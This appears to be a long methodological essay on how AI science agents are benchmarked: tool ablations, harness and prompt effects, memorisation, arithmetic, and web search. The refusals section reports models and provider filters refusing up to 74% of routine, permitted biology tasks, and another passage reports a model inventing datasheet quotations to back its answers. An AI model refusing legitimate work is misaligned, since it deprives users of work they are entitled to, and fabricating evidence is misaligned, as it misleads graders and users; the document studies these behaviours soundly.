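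Only some of the agents in the first results used the same tools. Bragg and colleagues label each agent by how far it relies on the standard tools. Of the 22 classes of agent, two used these tools exclusively, eight added their own to the standard search, and 12 used entirely custom tools. Asta v0 is in the last group, so its nine-point lead over ReAct may come from its tools as well as its design. It also divides the work among five specialised helpers that run on five different models.

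The cleanest comparison of models is within ReAct, where the harness and tools stay fixed. In ReAct, GPT-5 beat the older o3 by no more than five points on most of the benchmarks, and by 13 to 25 points on four of them. Yet several of Ai2's specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's developers may have tuned it for loops like ReAct. If so, even a perfectly controlled score for GPT-5 in ReAct would be a poor guide to how it performs in another harness. Changing the harness doesn't always make a large difference. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists MiniMax M3.1 Flash at 29.6% in the Claude Code harness on a test of computer-based tasks, and at 27.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

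The wording of the task also affects an agent's score. In its announcement of *AstaBench* (2025), Ai2 originally reported that its literature search agent, Paper Finder, scored more than double its closest rival on one benchmark. Ai2 later rewrote the instructions for two search tasks to match the grading more fairly. General agents then improved on that benchmark, while their costs on both tasks roughly doubled. Paper Finder was unaffected because it did not use the rewritten part of the instructions, and it kept a clear lead.

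Standard tools also weaken the argument that testing an agent with tools reflects realistic use. People who pay for Elicit, a commercial literature assistant, are partly buying its search and its collection of papers. If a tester replaces those with a shared library, the comparison becomes fairer but no longer describes the product. Ai2 says the standard tools let it separate reasoning from "mere access to knowledge", which is useful to someone building agents, but a buyer may reasonably want to know which product has the best access.

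This conflict is smaller for data analysis, where the problem can come with everything an agent needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a genetics test in which each agent gets the data files and an isolated workspace with standard scientific software. A scientist could plausibly work with the same files and programs, so the test loses little realism by keeping them constant across agents.

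Testers who score a product as it is should at least describe the model and tools it combines. Google DeepMind's model card gives separate scores with and without tools for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Claude Sonnet 5 trails Gemini 3.7 Flash on CharXiv by 7.5 points without tools and by 0.4 points with them. The LABBench2 scores in the same table aren't labelled as with or without tools, so a reader cannot tell from the table how much of the rise since March comes from better models and how much from a different set-up.

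Agent scores can be repeatable when the set-up is known. Inspect Evals reports a June 2026 rerun of GPT-5.2 on six parts of LABBench2, three of them with tools or a full agent. Each run used the closest available match to the original configuration. With tools, GPT-5.2 scored 79.9% on questions about papers, compared with 81.5% originally. All six scores were within one standard error of the originals, although the standard error for the 14 cloning tasks was 12.5 points.

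## The case for measuring the model and its tools separately

A developer may know that an agent's score is repeatable but not how to raise it. If an agent fails a task that needs both biology and programming, the model may lack the biological knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but write a program that crashes. More training in biology would help only in the first case. A developer cannot distinguish the two failures using only a score with tools, and cannot learn from a score without tools whether the model could have carried out the work. Some researchers therefore want tests that separately measure a model's knowledge, its skill with tools, and each tool's contribution.

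In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, acribbs makes a similar complaint about tests that report a single average. Building a workflow from named tools, choosing the tools, recovering from a corrupted input file and judging what the results mean are different skills, and a model can be excellent at one and dangerously poor at another. The research organisation RAND assessed two skills separately. It used written questions to test whether models could choose a suitable biological design tool for a job, then ran two case studies in which agents tried to navigate a tool's code and do simple tasks with it.

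### DISSECT's matched pairs

*Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a 2026 benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks for agents. It includes two matched pairs of tasks, which cover molecular biology and biosecurity reasoning. The tasks in each pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires the agent to run code. A model that fails both tasks probably lacks the knowledge. If it fails only the task that requires code, it has the knowledge, and the obstacle is more likely to be the programming.

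Some models scored near the maximum on tasks without code and near zero on tasks that required it. The rank order of the models could also change between the two versions, so a laboratory choosing the best model for biology might have chosen a different one depending on which version it used. Code tools could also worsen results on tasks that depended mainly on reasoning.

Two pairs are very little evidence, and *Same Biology, Different Scores* calls the findings preliminary. One unclear instruction or missing software library in a coding version could cause the same sharp drop in score. Estimating how common the problem is would take many more pairs from several fields. Still, the two pairs are enough to show that a low score on an agentic biology test is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the biology.

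DISSECT also differs from a tool ablation, in which the questions stay the same and the tool is optional. DISSECT's coding versions add a requirement, so a collapse in scores shows that the requirement is hard to meet, not that a code interpreter hurts performance.

Tools can also fix failures that look like the result of poor training. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) tested six models, varying their access to tools separately from their access to the task history. Without tools, every model met some of the design requirements more often than it met all of them, and access to tools resolved these failures. A tester who saw only the runs without tools might have recommended more training in following instructions.

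### What an agent loses when a tester removes a tool

Removing a tool to measure its contribution can give an ambiguous result, because many tools do two jobs at once. A database tool runs searches, and its replies also show the agent what the database contains and what its fields are called. Without the tool, the agent loses both the searches and this overview, and the tester cannot tell from the drop in score which loss mattered. The distinction affects what a developer should build. If the agent needed only the overview, a simple read-only list might do the job more cheaply.

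Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* by adding a third condition. They replace the tool with a read-only substitute that supplies the same information but performs none of the tool's work.

| Condition | Agent has the tool's operation | Agent has the tool's information |
|---|---|---|
| A, the full agent | Yes | Yes |
| S, the read-only substitute | No | Yes |
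| C, the agent without the tool | No | No |

A and S differ only in the operation, and S and C differ only in the information. Let SR be the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. The ablation effect is SR(A) − SR(C). Subtracting SR(S) and adding it back changes nothing, and regrouping the terms gives

SR(A) − SR(C) = [SR(A) − SR(S)] + [SR(S) − SR(C)]

The first bracket is the effect of the tool's operation when the agent has the information either way. The second is the effect of the information when the agent has to do the work itself. Either can be negative, and each is a net figure, since a tool may correct some answers and introduce errors into others.

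The bracketed terms have these meanings only if the substitute gives the agent the same information the tool would have given it. The equation alone can't establish this, because it holds for any three numbers.

### A worked example from business databases

Khoeurn and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions by querying databases. This is not a scientific task, so their results don't directly measure scientific ability. They used 332 tasks from the public benchmark Spider 2.0-Lite, with databases that run on two systems, SQLite and BigQuery. The agent has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and succeeds if the query returns the right table.

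The agent can see a list of business terms, such as "album ID", but not the names of the database's tables and columns. The tool under test is a translator that takes a structured request in business terms from the agent and returns SQL containing the real names. The instructions forbid the agent from looking up those names in the database's catalogue, so the translator is its only direct source for them.

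In condition C, the agent has no translator and has to guess the table and column names. In condition S, it gets a lookup tool that returns the table and column behind each business term but writes no SQL. Khoeurn and colleagues ran every condition three times. The table shows four of their eight settings, including one in which they replaced all the real names with meaningless codes.

| Success rate (%) or difference (points) | A | S | C | A − C | A − S | S − C |
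|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with coded names | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |

In the first row, an ordinary ablation finds that the translator adds 6.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is the sum of two significant effects. Seeing the real names raised the agent's score by 24.9 points, while having to get them through the translator lowered it by 18.3. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that the translator hardly matters.

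The two SQLite rows show how misleading the ablation can be. Without the translator, Gemini could often guess the original names because they resembled the business terms, but it could not guess the codes. The ablation effect was therefore 3.2 points with the original names and 56.8 with the codes, which made the translator look indispensable. Yet the effect of the translator's own operation was −8.4 points in both rows, so it had not become any better at writing SQL.

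Khoeurn and colleagues checked whether the substitute matched the tool by counting the column names the agent saw before it answered. On BigQuery, Gemini saw 13.6 on average with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup, including 92% and 95%, respectively, of the columns in the reference query. In a minority of runs, the agent saw fewer of the needed columns with the translator, often after a failed request, but most of the translator's disadvantage remained in the other runs.

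Their logs suggest that the translator hurt partly because Gemini spent turns on it and then usually wrote the query itself. Gemini used the translator's SQL in its final query in only about 10 of 197 BigQuery tasks per run. Of the tasks that Gemini solved with the lookup but not with the translator, about a quarter ended in a wrong answer after Gemini requested a business measure that the translator could not process. A better translator might therefore help.

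The lookup outperformed the translator in all eight settings, significantly in six, but all eight used the same agent and one family of tasks. The conditions also differed in their prompts and in the number of tokens the agent used, so the first bracket measures the translator's whole interface rather than its SQL alone. Between two identical runs on BigQuery, 18% to 22% of tasks switched between right and wrong, so chance could easily have produced a gap of a few points in a single run.

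### Applying the split to a scientific database

*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can retrieve data from NCBI Virus, a public collection of viral sequences that virologists usually search through a web page. For each of 120 requests, an agent had to find all the sequences that met certain conditions, such as host, place and date of collection. When the agents chose their own retrieval method, their average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. With gget virus, a retrieval program that Luebbert's team built for this database, every agent scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%.

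These scores correspond to C and A. They are strong evidence that the program helps, but without a condition like S, they cannot show whether the agents needed the program's filtering or a complete view of the records.

The program breaks large downloads into batches, has the database's servers apply the filters they support, and applies the rest itself. It also shows the agent information about each sequence, which, according to scverse's *gget virus* documentation, includes linked metadata and, optionally, gene and protein annotations. A read-only substitute could return those details for every candidate sequence and leave the filtering to the agent.

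Luebbert reports that agents found too few sequences when they failed to download a large set of results, and too many when they applied filters incorrectly. A substitute that listed every candidate might fix the incomplete downloads, and that gain would appear in SR(S) − SR(C). The filtering errors would probably remain, and any gain from avoiding them would appear in SR(A) − SR(S). Where to draw the line is partly a choice, because downloading everything is work that the program does, but it produces a complete view.

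Matching the information would also be harder than in the SQL study. The retrieval program returns only the sequences that meet the conditions, and a substitute that did the same would give the agent the answer. The substitute would have to include the other candidates, so the agent would see more than it does with the tool. Extra information can hurt performance. Khoeurn and colleagues also tried a lookup that showed whole tables' worth of columns. With the original names, their weakest model scored 6.2 points higher with this lookup than with the matched one, while the stronger models scored 1.2 to 7.4 points lower, though not all these differences were significant.

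Removing evidence from a prompt creates a similar ambiguity. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a file of evidence about a gene and a disease and asked whether a drug programme would advance beyond Phase II trials. Deleting the file raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6%. The deletion also shortened the prompt and changed its format, and the control conditions could not separate these effects from the loss of the evidence, so the result does not establish that the model ignored the evidence.

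The effect of deleting information from a prompt also depends on what else the prompt contains. On 35 questions about biological databases from LAB-Bench, hiding the names of genes and other entities cut accuracy from 62.9% to 17.1%, because the name identified the record. On 21 sequence questions, where the sequences stayed in the prompt, hiding the names did not lower accuracy.

### Tools that the agent never calls

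An agent can have access to a tool and never use it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a candidate task that seemed perfect for testing a tool, but an agent worked on it for 41 turns without ever calling the tool. The agents with and without access had effectively received the same treatment, so Jarmak dropped the task from the comparison.

A tool's average effect on a test understates how much it helps when the agent uses it on only some questions. Suppose an agent calls a search tool on 35% of questions and the tool raises accuracy on those by 20 points. If having the tool doesn't affect the other questions, the average gain over the whole test is only 7 points. A small gain could therefore come from a poor tool that the agent uses all the time, or from a useful tool that it rarely uses, in which case the agent should be trained to use it more.

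Scientific agents sometimes leave their tools unused on most questions. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them research questions with no known answers. Jeong therefore counted a question as solved if the response earned at least half the marks on a checklist, for example by citing real evidence and admitting what is uncertain. On a harder set of 525 questions, GLM-5.1 made no tool calls on 65% and DeepSeek-V4 made none on 62%. In these cases, the models either declined to answer or relied on memory. Qwen3.6 skipped its tools on only 22% of the set, so the questions alone do not explain why the other two models skipped theirs so often.

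Jeong then tested GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 with and without tools on 657 questions that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 had all failed in an earlier round. GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. Because the confidence intervals overlap for both models, Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage. But overlapping intervals are a weak test. GPT-5.5's 5.9-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, so tools probably did help it a little.

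Keeping only the runs in which the agent called the tool can bias the results. An agent may search mainly when it is unsure, and those runs would then contain the harder questions. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who do not take their treatment. As *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) explains, the effect if everyone had followed the protocol differs from the effect among those who did. Trials can avoid this bias with an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone as assigned. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the term "intention-to-treat" to AI tools and notes that people who never use the tool dilute its measured effect.

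*OpenVLHarness* (2026) offers a partial check for agents that work with images. For each tool, it compares the agent's accuracy with that of the same model without tools, separately for questions where the agent called that tool and questions where it did not. If the two differences are equal, that tool alone probably did not cause the gain. The result is only a correlation, because the agent chose when to call the tool and could use others on the same question.

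Jarmak recommends recording how often the agent called the tool, what it requested and what the tool returned. Testers can then exclude tasks on which the agent didn't use the tool, provided they set that rule before seeing the results. The runs without the tool also need checking. Luebbert reports that in one of GPT-5.5's 360 runs without gget virus, the model found the program by itself and used it. Of its three attempts at that question, only this one gave the right answer.

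### Refusals that depend on the set-up

Models decline some biology questions on safety grounds, and DISSECT's results suggest that tools can affect when they do. In some cases, adding a tool interface triggered refusals that disappeared without it. If a model refuses a fifth of the questions only when it has tools, its score with tools could fall by up to 20 points even if the tools work perfectly. A tester who counted only right and wrong answers might blame the drop on the model's programming.

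Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark of 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. They ran each task three times with 16 combinations of model and harness. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Most combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the red-team ones.

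A refusal can come from the model or from a filter that its provider runs separately. Wintermute and colleagues identified filter refusals by each provider's standard message or status code, then used another model to find the tested model's own refusals in the remaining records. Filters caused most refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. When a filter blocks a request before the model starts work, the result doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

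Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks (r = 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals depend on a request's wording rather than the underlying biology. That is plausible, since the routine tasks contain more alarming keywords, but a general difference in strictness between providers could produce the same correlation. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses a more direct design, with sets of three prompts that share a framing and differ only in the biological target and its risk class.

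Refusals are hard to score because they are not always mistakes. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave agents 111 tasks on working out biological function from experimental data. When they excluded refusals, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness came first with 50.3%. When they counted refusals as failures, it fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 in the Grok Build harness with 44.1%. Excluding refusals means scoring each model on a different set of questions, but counting them as failures penalises caution that may be justified.

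The harness can also change how often the same model refuses. Opus 5 refused 57 of its 333 runs in Claude Code and 31 in a simpler harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. On one group of 13 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got 100% of its answered attempts right in the PI harness and 58% in Claude Code, largely because it refused tasks in PI that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. The scores were 38% and 36% when refusals were counted as failures. A tester who split the variation in scores between model and harness could easily have mistaken the original gap for a difference in how well the harnesses worked.

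Filters also change over time. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of questions rose by almost 30% within three months because of new provider-level blocks. Scores with and without tools are therefore safer to compare when collected at about the same time. Restrictions can also prevent testers from using some models at all. Luebbert's worked examples on Ebola sequences used Claude Sonnet 4 because biosafety restrictions ruled out newer public Anthropic models.

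Testers can reduce the problem by reporting refusals separately for each condition and recording whether each refusal came from the filter or the model. They can also compare scores only on questions that the model attempted both with and without tools, though the result may not apply to the questions it refused.

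## Does a score without tools measure reasoning?

A closed-book score still depends on recall of facts, accuracy at unaided arithmetic, and chance, so taking away search and code does not completely isolate the model's reasoning.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the pH of a 0.10 molar solution of acetic acid. The model first has to recall the acid's dissociation constant, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which measures how readily it releases hydrogen ions. It then has to recognise that acetic acid is weak, so the hydrogen ion concentration is roughly the square root of the product of that constant and 0.10. Finally, it has to calculate the square root and a logarithm to get a pH of about 2.9. Only the second step is chemical reasoning. A model that recalls the wrong constant or miscalculates the square root scores zero, just like one that treats acetic acid as a strong acid and answers 1.0.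 A model that has seen the question before, or guesses well, can answer correctly without any of these steps.

### Remembered facts

In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. With the datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 found all 25 values in each of three runs. In a separate test, Ye and Lin removed every document tool, so any answer had to come from memory.

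Claude then answered 17 of the 25 questions and got seven right. Six of these were among the 11 questions about a barometer, the most widely documented of the three components. It got one of nine right for a light sensor and none of five for a discontinued current sensor, which Ye and Lin had picked because training data probably contained little about it. If the seven right answers were distributed at random among the 25 questions, six or more would be about the barometer only about once in 70 tries. The questions also asked for different quantities for each component, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

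Scores also depended on how often a model answered. GPT-5.1 answered only two questions and got one right, and Qwen3.6-27B answered five and got none right. Claude's lead over GPT-5.1 may therefore be partly because it answered from memory more often. All seven of Claude's right answers came with an invented quotation from the datasheet, so a grader could not have used the evidence Claude cited to tell where an answer came from.

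Ye and Lin also describe an earlier run in which a Qwen model gave the right values without opening a datasheet. That is weaker evidence of recall because the prompts still contained the answers by mistake.

Recall limits scores on harder questions as well as on datasheet lookups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, combined questions from ten science benchmarks and added relevant facts to the prompts. They extracted the facts from the written reasoning of a model that had worked on the same question. Some ordinary models with these facts scored at least 10% higher than counterparts that had extra training in reasoning but no supplied facts. When both kinds of model had the facts, the reasoning models did better. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving the right knowledge from the weights is a critical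 bottleneck. However, a model given a list of relevant facts doesn't have to work out which facts matter, and doing so is arguably part of reasoning.

Recall and reasoning are hard to separate inside the model as well. Li and colleagues found that facts taken from a reasoning model's output could help its base model even when the base model already knew them. Reasoning seems to have helped the model recall the relevant facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but small effect. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1% and 1.3%, but did not help on competition mathematics.

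### Remembered questions

A model may also have seen the test questions in training. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs of this in MMLU, a public multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each one. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of all the questions and 18.1% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The rates for single subjects, such as philosophy's 66.7%, mean little because each is based on only nine questions.

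Finding a question on the web does not prove that a model trained on it, or that training on it changed the model's answer. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about four points to accuracy, but they calculated this from a formula (accuracy × share flagged × 0.4) and did not compare scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

Their second experiment comes closer to measuring an effect. GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions in two ways, once in different words and once with key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy across six models was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on those with descriptions. The paper's breakdown by subject gives the original accuracy as 66.0%, which would make the larger drop 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Memorised wording is only one possible cause of the drops. A rewrite can also make a question less clear,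 and replacing a name with a description adds the step of working out what the description refers to.

A third test flagged 72.5% of the questions because models could restore a missing word or much of a missing wrong option. Language models can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen, so the share of memorised questions is probably much lower.

### Arithmetic and keeping track

Arithmetic is easier to separate from the rest, because a tester can supply a calculator. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 44 kinds of computer-generated problem, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudoku. It tested nine models without tools, with a calculator, with a code interpreter, with web search, and with all three tools together. The table gives some of GPT-5's results.

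| Correct answers (%) | No tools | Calculator | Code | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 82.4 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 82.6 |
| Division | 78.6 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| Continuing a geometric sequence | 54.2 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 54.4 |
| Sorting a list | 87.2 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 87.4 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 34.2 | 35.1 | 78.4 | 34.4 |
| Sudoku (9×9) | 12.3 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 12.4 |

If a calculator turns a model's wrong answer into a right one, the model's closed-book failure was in arithmetic rather than scientific reasoning, because a calculator cannot choose the formula or the numbers to put into it. In the acetic acid example, a calculator corrects the bad square root but does not help the model that answers 1.0. Testers need several runs both with and without the calculator before they conclude that a failure was only in arithmetic.

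The conclusion is weaker for code, because a program can do some of the reasoning. A model can solve a Sudoku by writing a program that tries every digit, without making any of the deductions the puzzle normally requires.

The Tower of Hanoi is a harder case. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks take at least 127 moves. In one example, Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves, lost track of the disks and then made an illegal move. It apparently had the right method but failed to carry it out. Srivastava and colleagues count this as a relevant failure because they consider correct execution of a known procedure "a prerequisite for genuine reasoning". That is reasonable for a long scientific argument, where a model has to keep its assumptions and signs consistent even if it has tools, but less convincing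 for a list of 127 moves, which a scientist would leave to a computer.

The sizes of the gains in BeyondBench are less certain than their direction. On the easy problems, GPT-5-nano scored 58.3% without tools, 71.8% with code, and 96.2% with code, a calculator and web search together. The calculator alone added only about four points and web search alone 0.3, so some other setting, such as the amount of reasoning allowed, may also have changed.

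BeyondBench consists of puzzles and mathematics, which need almost no scientific knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (Rithvik, 2026) tested 15 models on five numerical physics problems, with and without Python. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 46.7% when models could run Python, while token use per problem tripled from about 6,000 to 18,300.

| Correct answers (%) | Without code | With code |
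|---|---|---|
| Energy states of a displaced wavepacket | 24.4 | 53.3 |
| Wavepacket crossing a barrier | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| Entanglement of two particles over time | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Lowest energy of a rotor | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Final state of a decaying atom | 82.2 | 66.7 |

Rithvik attributes the drop on the last problem to faulty code. The atom loses energy and nothing replaces it, so it must end in its lowest state. A model can reach this answer without calculating anything, but some models instead wrote a program to simulate the decay and got the simulation wrong.

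These results are weak evidence about whether code helps or hurts. Rithvik ran each problem three times per model without code but only once with it, and three of the 15 models differed between the conditions. On the decaying atom problem, correct answers fell from 37 out of 45 without code to 10 out of 15 with it, which could easily be chance.

Two of the five answer keys are also wrong for the problems as printed. In the first problem, a wavepacket of width σ = 1.5 sits a distance x₀ = 2.5 from the centre of a harmonic oscillator, and the model has to find the probability that it is above the lowest energy state. In the problem's units this is

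P = 1 − [2σ / (1 + σ²)] × exp[−x₀² / (1 + σ²)] ≈ 0.865

The key gives 0.71 ± 0.03, although another option, 0.83 ± 0.03, is much closer to the correct value. In the entanglement problem, both parts of the starting state have the same energy, so the entanglement stays at its initial value of 0.866, which none of the options includes. Without these two problems, average accuracy falls from 46.7% without code to 42.2% with it, the exact reverse of the published result. The 45 runs left in the code condition are too few to show that code hurts accuracy, but the published gain depends on the two faulty questions.

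### Lucky guesses

On a test with k options, suppose a model knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score s is

s = p + (1 − p)/k, so p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 40% with four options would then mean that the model knew only 20% of the answers.

This correction fails when models do not guess at random. On Rithvik's barrier problem, models scored 11.1%, where random guessing would give 25%, so the formula gives a p of about −19%. One wrong option, 0.23, is the answer for a particle with a single exact momentum. The question asks about a wavepacket, which has a range of momenta, and the keyed answer is 0.54. Many models may have used the simpler formula and found its result among the options. Their mistake would then be one of physics, which is what a closed-book test is supposed to detect. Conversely, a model that can rule out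 two of the four options will score higher than random guessing would, because it will be right half the time when it guesses.

Open-ended answers, like those in LABBench2, remove most of this luck, but they do not prevent recall or slips in arithmetic.

### Better questions as a defence

Supporters of closed-book testing can answer much of this criticism without giving the model tools by changing the questions, for example by generating new ones for every test. BeyondBench can produce more than 10¹⁵ versions of each task, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it gets. Web search raised GPT-5's score by 16 to 17 points on three public sets of mathematics problems, but by only 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hard tasks.

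Newer questions also show fewer signs of memorisation. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) flags a question as memorised if a model predicts its text less well after seeing other questions from the same dataset. For Qwen3-4B, this test flagged 45.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 28.2% of the school-level set GSM8K, but none of the newer GSM8K+. The test produces false positives, since it also flagged 14.9% of MATH for a model whose training data predated the benchmark. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reconstruct missing wrong options in multiple-choice questions. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

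Testing a model on new questions does not control for its practice on similar ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that has seen the test questions from one that has seen thousands of the same type. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

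To measure how much practice can help, Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 generated problems and tested them on different ones. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 61.6% to 89.2% on the easy problems and from 16.4% to 28.6% on the hard ones. They regard this as genuine learning of algorithms, whereas Nwadike and colleagues would suspect pattern completion. The disagreement matters less if the goal is to predict how a model will do on more problems of the same kind. A score that depends on practice is a poorer guide to performance in research, where the next problem may be unlike any in training.

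Even with new numbers, the model must still recall facts and do its own arithmetic. Science questions are also harder to generate than puzzles, because a program can check a Sudoku solution but often cannot check a claim about a cell. SciPredict avoided this problem by using recent experiments, but this method provides new answers only as fast as scientists publish them.

Testers in any subject can keep their questions off the web by not publishing them. Reddy M and Karmakar recommend writing at least 100 to 200 private questions per field after the models' training cutoffs and trying them on people first to set the difficulty, but they did not run such a test themselves. A model can still recall the facts a private question needs, and outsiders have a harder time finding errors like those in the quantum mechanics answer keys. Testers who cannot run the model themselves also have to send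 the questions to the developer's servers.

Renaming the entities in a question keeps a model from using a familiar name to recall the answer. If a question calls acetic acid "compound X", the model cannot recall that vinegar has a pH of about 3. It also cannot recall the acid's dissociation constant, so the question has to supply it. The question then tests reasoning from given facts much more directly, but no longer tests whether the model knows which facts it needs. Li and colleagues warn that tests built to separate reasoning from knowledge are often artificial and cover narrow subjects.

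Testers can also vary the difficulty while keeping the required facts the same. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi do not change with the number of disks, yet most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. Forgetting the rules cannot explain this drop, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so the comparison does not separate the effect of harder planning from that of more bookkeeping.

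Li and colleagues varied how much the model was allowed to reason. They kept the 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly at low reasoning effort and correctly at high effort. People who checked a sample of the wrong answers attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. GPT-5 scored 3.0 points higher at high effort than at low effort on the full collection, and 12.2 points higher on the selected questions. GPT-5 was not used to select the questions, so luck in the selection cannot easily explain the larger gap. But extra reasoning can also help a model recall facts and check its arithmetic, and the gains were larger on questions that involved mathematics.

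Nwadike and colleagues would grade the model's written steps as well as its answer. In the acetic acid example, this would show whether the model used the wrong formula or miscalculated the square root. This method works only if the written steps produced the answer, and Claude's invented datasheet quotations are a reason to check that they did.

### The evidence still missing

Li and colleagues varied the facts in the prompt, while Srivastava and colleagues varied the tools on problems that require almost no facts. A stronger experiment would vary both on the same science questions. Each model would answer with and without the necessary facts, and with and without a calculator, several times in each of the four conditions. The questions would need new numbers and checked answer keys. Mistakes a model still made with both the facts and the calculator would be much better evidence of faulty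 reasoning than a closed-book score.

Testers could also run the same models with reasoning switched off, as *Thinking to Recall* (2026) does for factual questions. This changes how much a model reasons but not what its weights contain. The experiment would show how much of the decline in scores from one domain to several on XDomainBench comes from facts the models fail to recall, and how many of the calculation errors that Wang and colleagues noticed on FrontierScience led to wrong answers.

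## Does a score with web search measure research?

An agent with web search can answer a test question correctly without doing much research. It may have learned the answer in training and used search only to confirm it, or it may have found a copy of the test with the answers. Either way, its score is a poor guide to how well it would answer an unfamiliar question whose answer nobody has posted online.

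### Knowing the answer before searching

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that agents confirm what they already know. They mainly used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to require long web searches. One typical question describes a college by past events, such as a 2003 graduation ceremony, and asks for its name.

Six models were first tested without tools on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Their pass@4 scores, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of four attempts, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

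Pass@4 gives a model four chances to guess, so a good closed-book score on Humanity's Last Exam is not surprising. The BrowseComp results are more informative: MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. Their scores with tools were only about three points apart, so a tester who saw just those scores wouldn't know that DeepSeek depended on search far more than MiniMax did.

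Newer models store even more knowledge. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from four existing benchmarks to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol once without tools and once with search over the collection, and checked how many of the facts linking each question to its answer were supported by the documents the agent retrieved.

| GPT-6.1 Sol (%) | Correct without tools | Correct with search | Facts supported by retrieved documents |
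|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (80 questions) | 52.5 | 85.0 | 75.5 |
| Total Recall QA (68) | 86.8 | 94.1 | 79.7 |
| DeepSearchQA (71) | 70.4 | 90.1 | 75.7 |
| HotpotQA (204) | 89.7 | 94.6 | 90.2 |

On all four sets, accuracy was higher than the share of supported facts. The agents probably recalled some of the unsupported facts from memory, although a question with many clues may be answerable without all of them, and the annotations may have missed some supporting documents.

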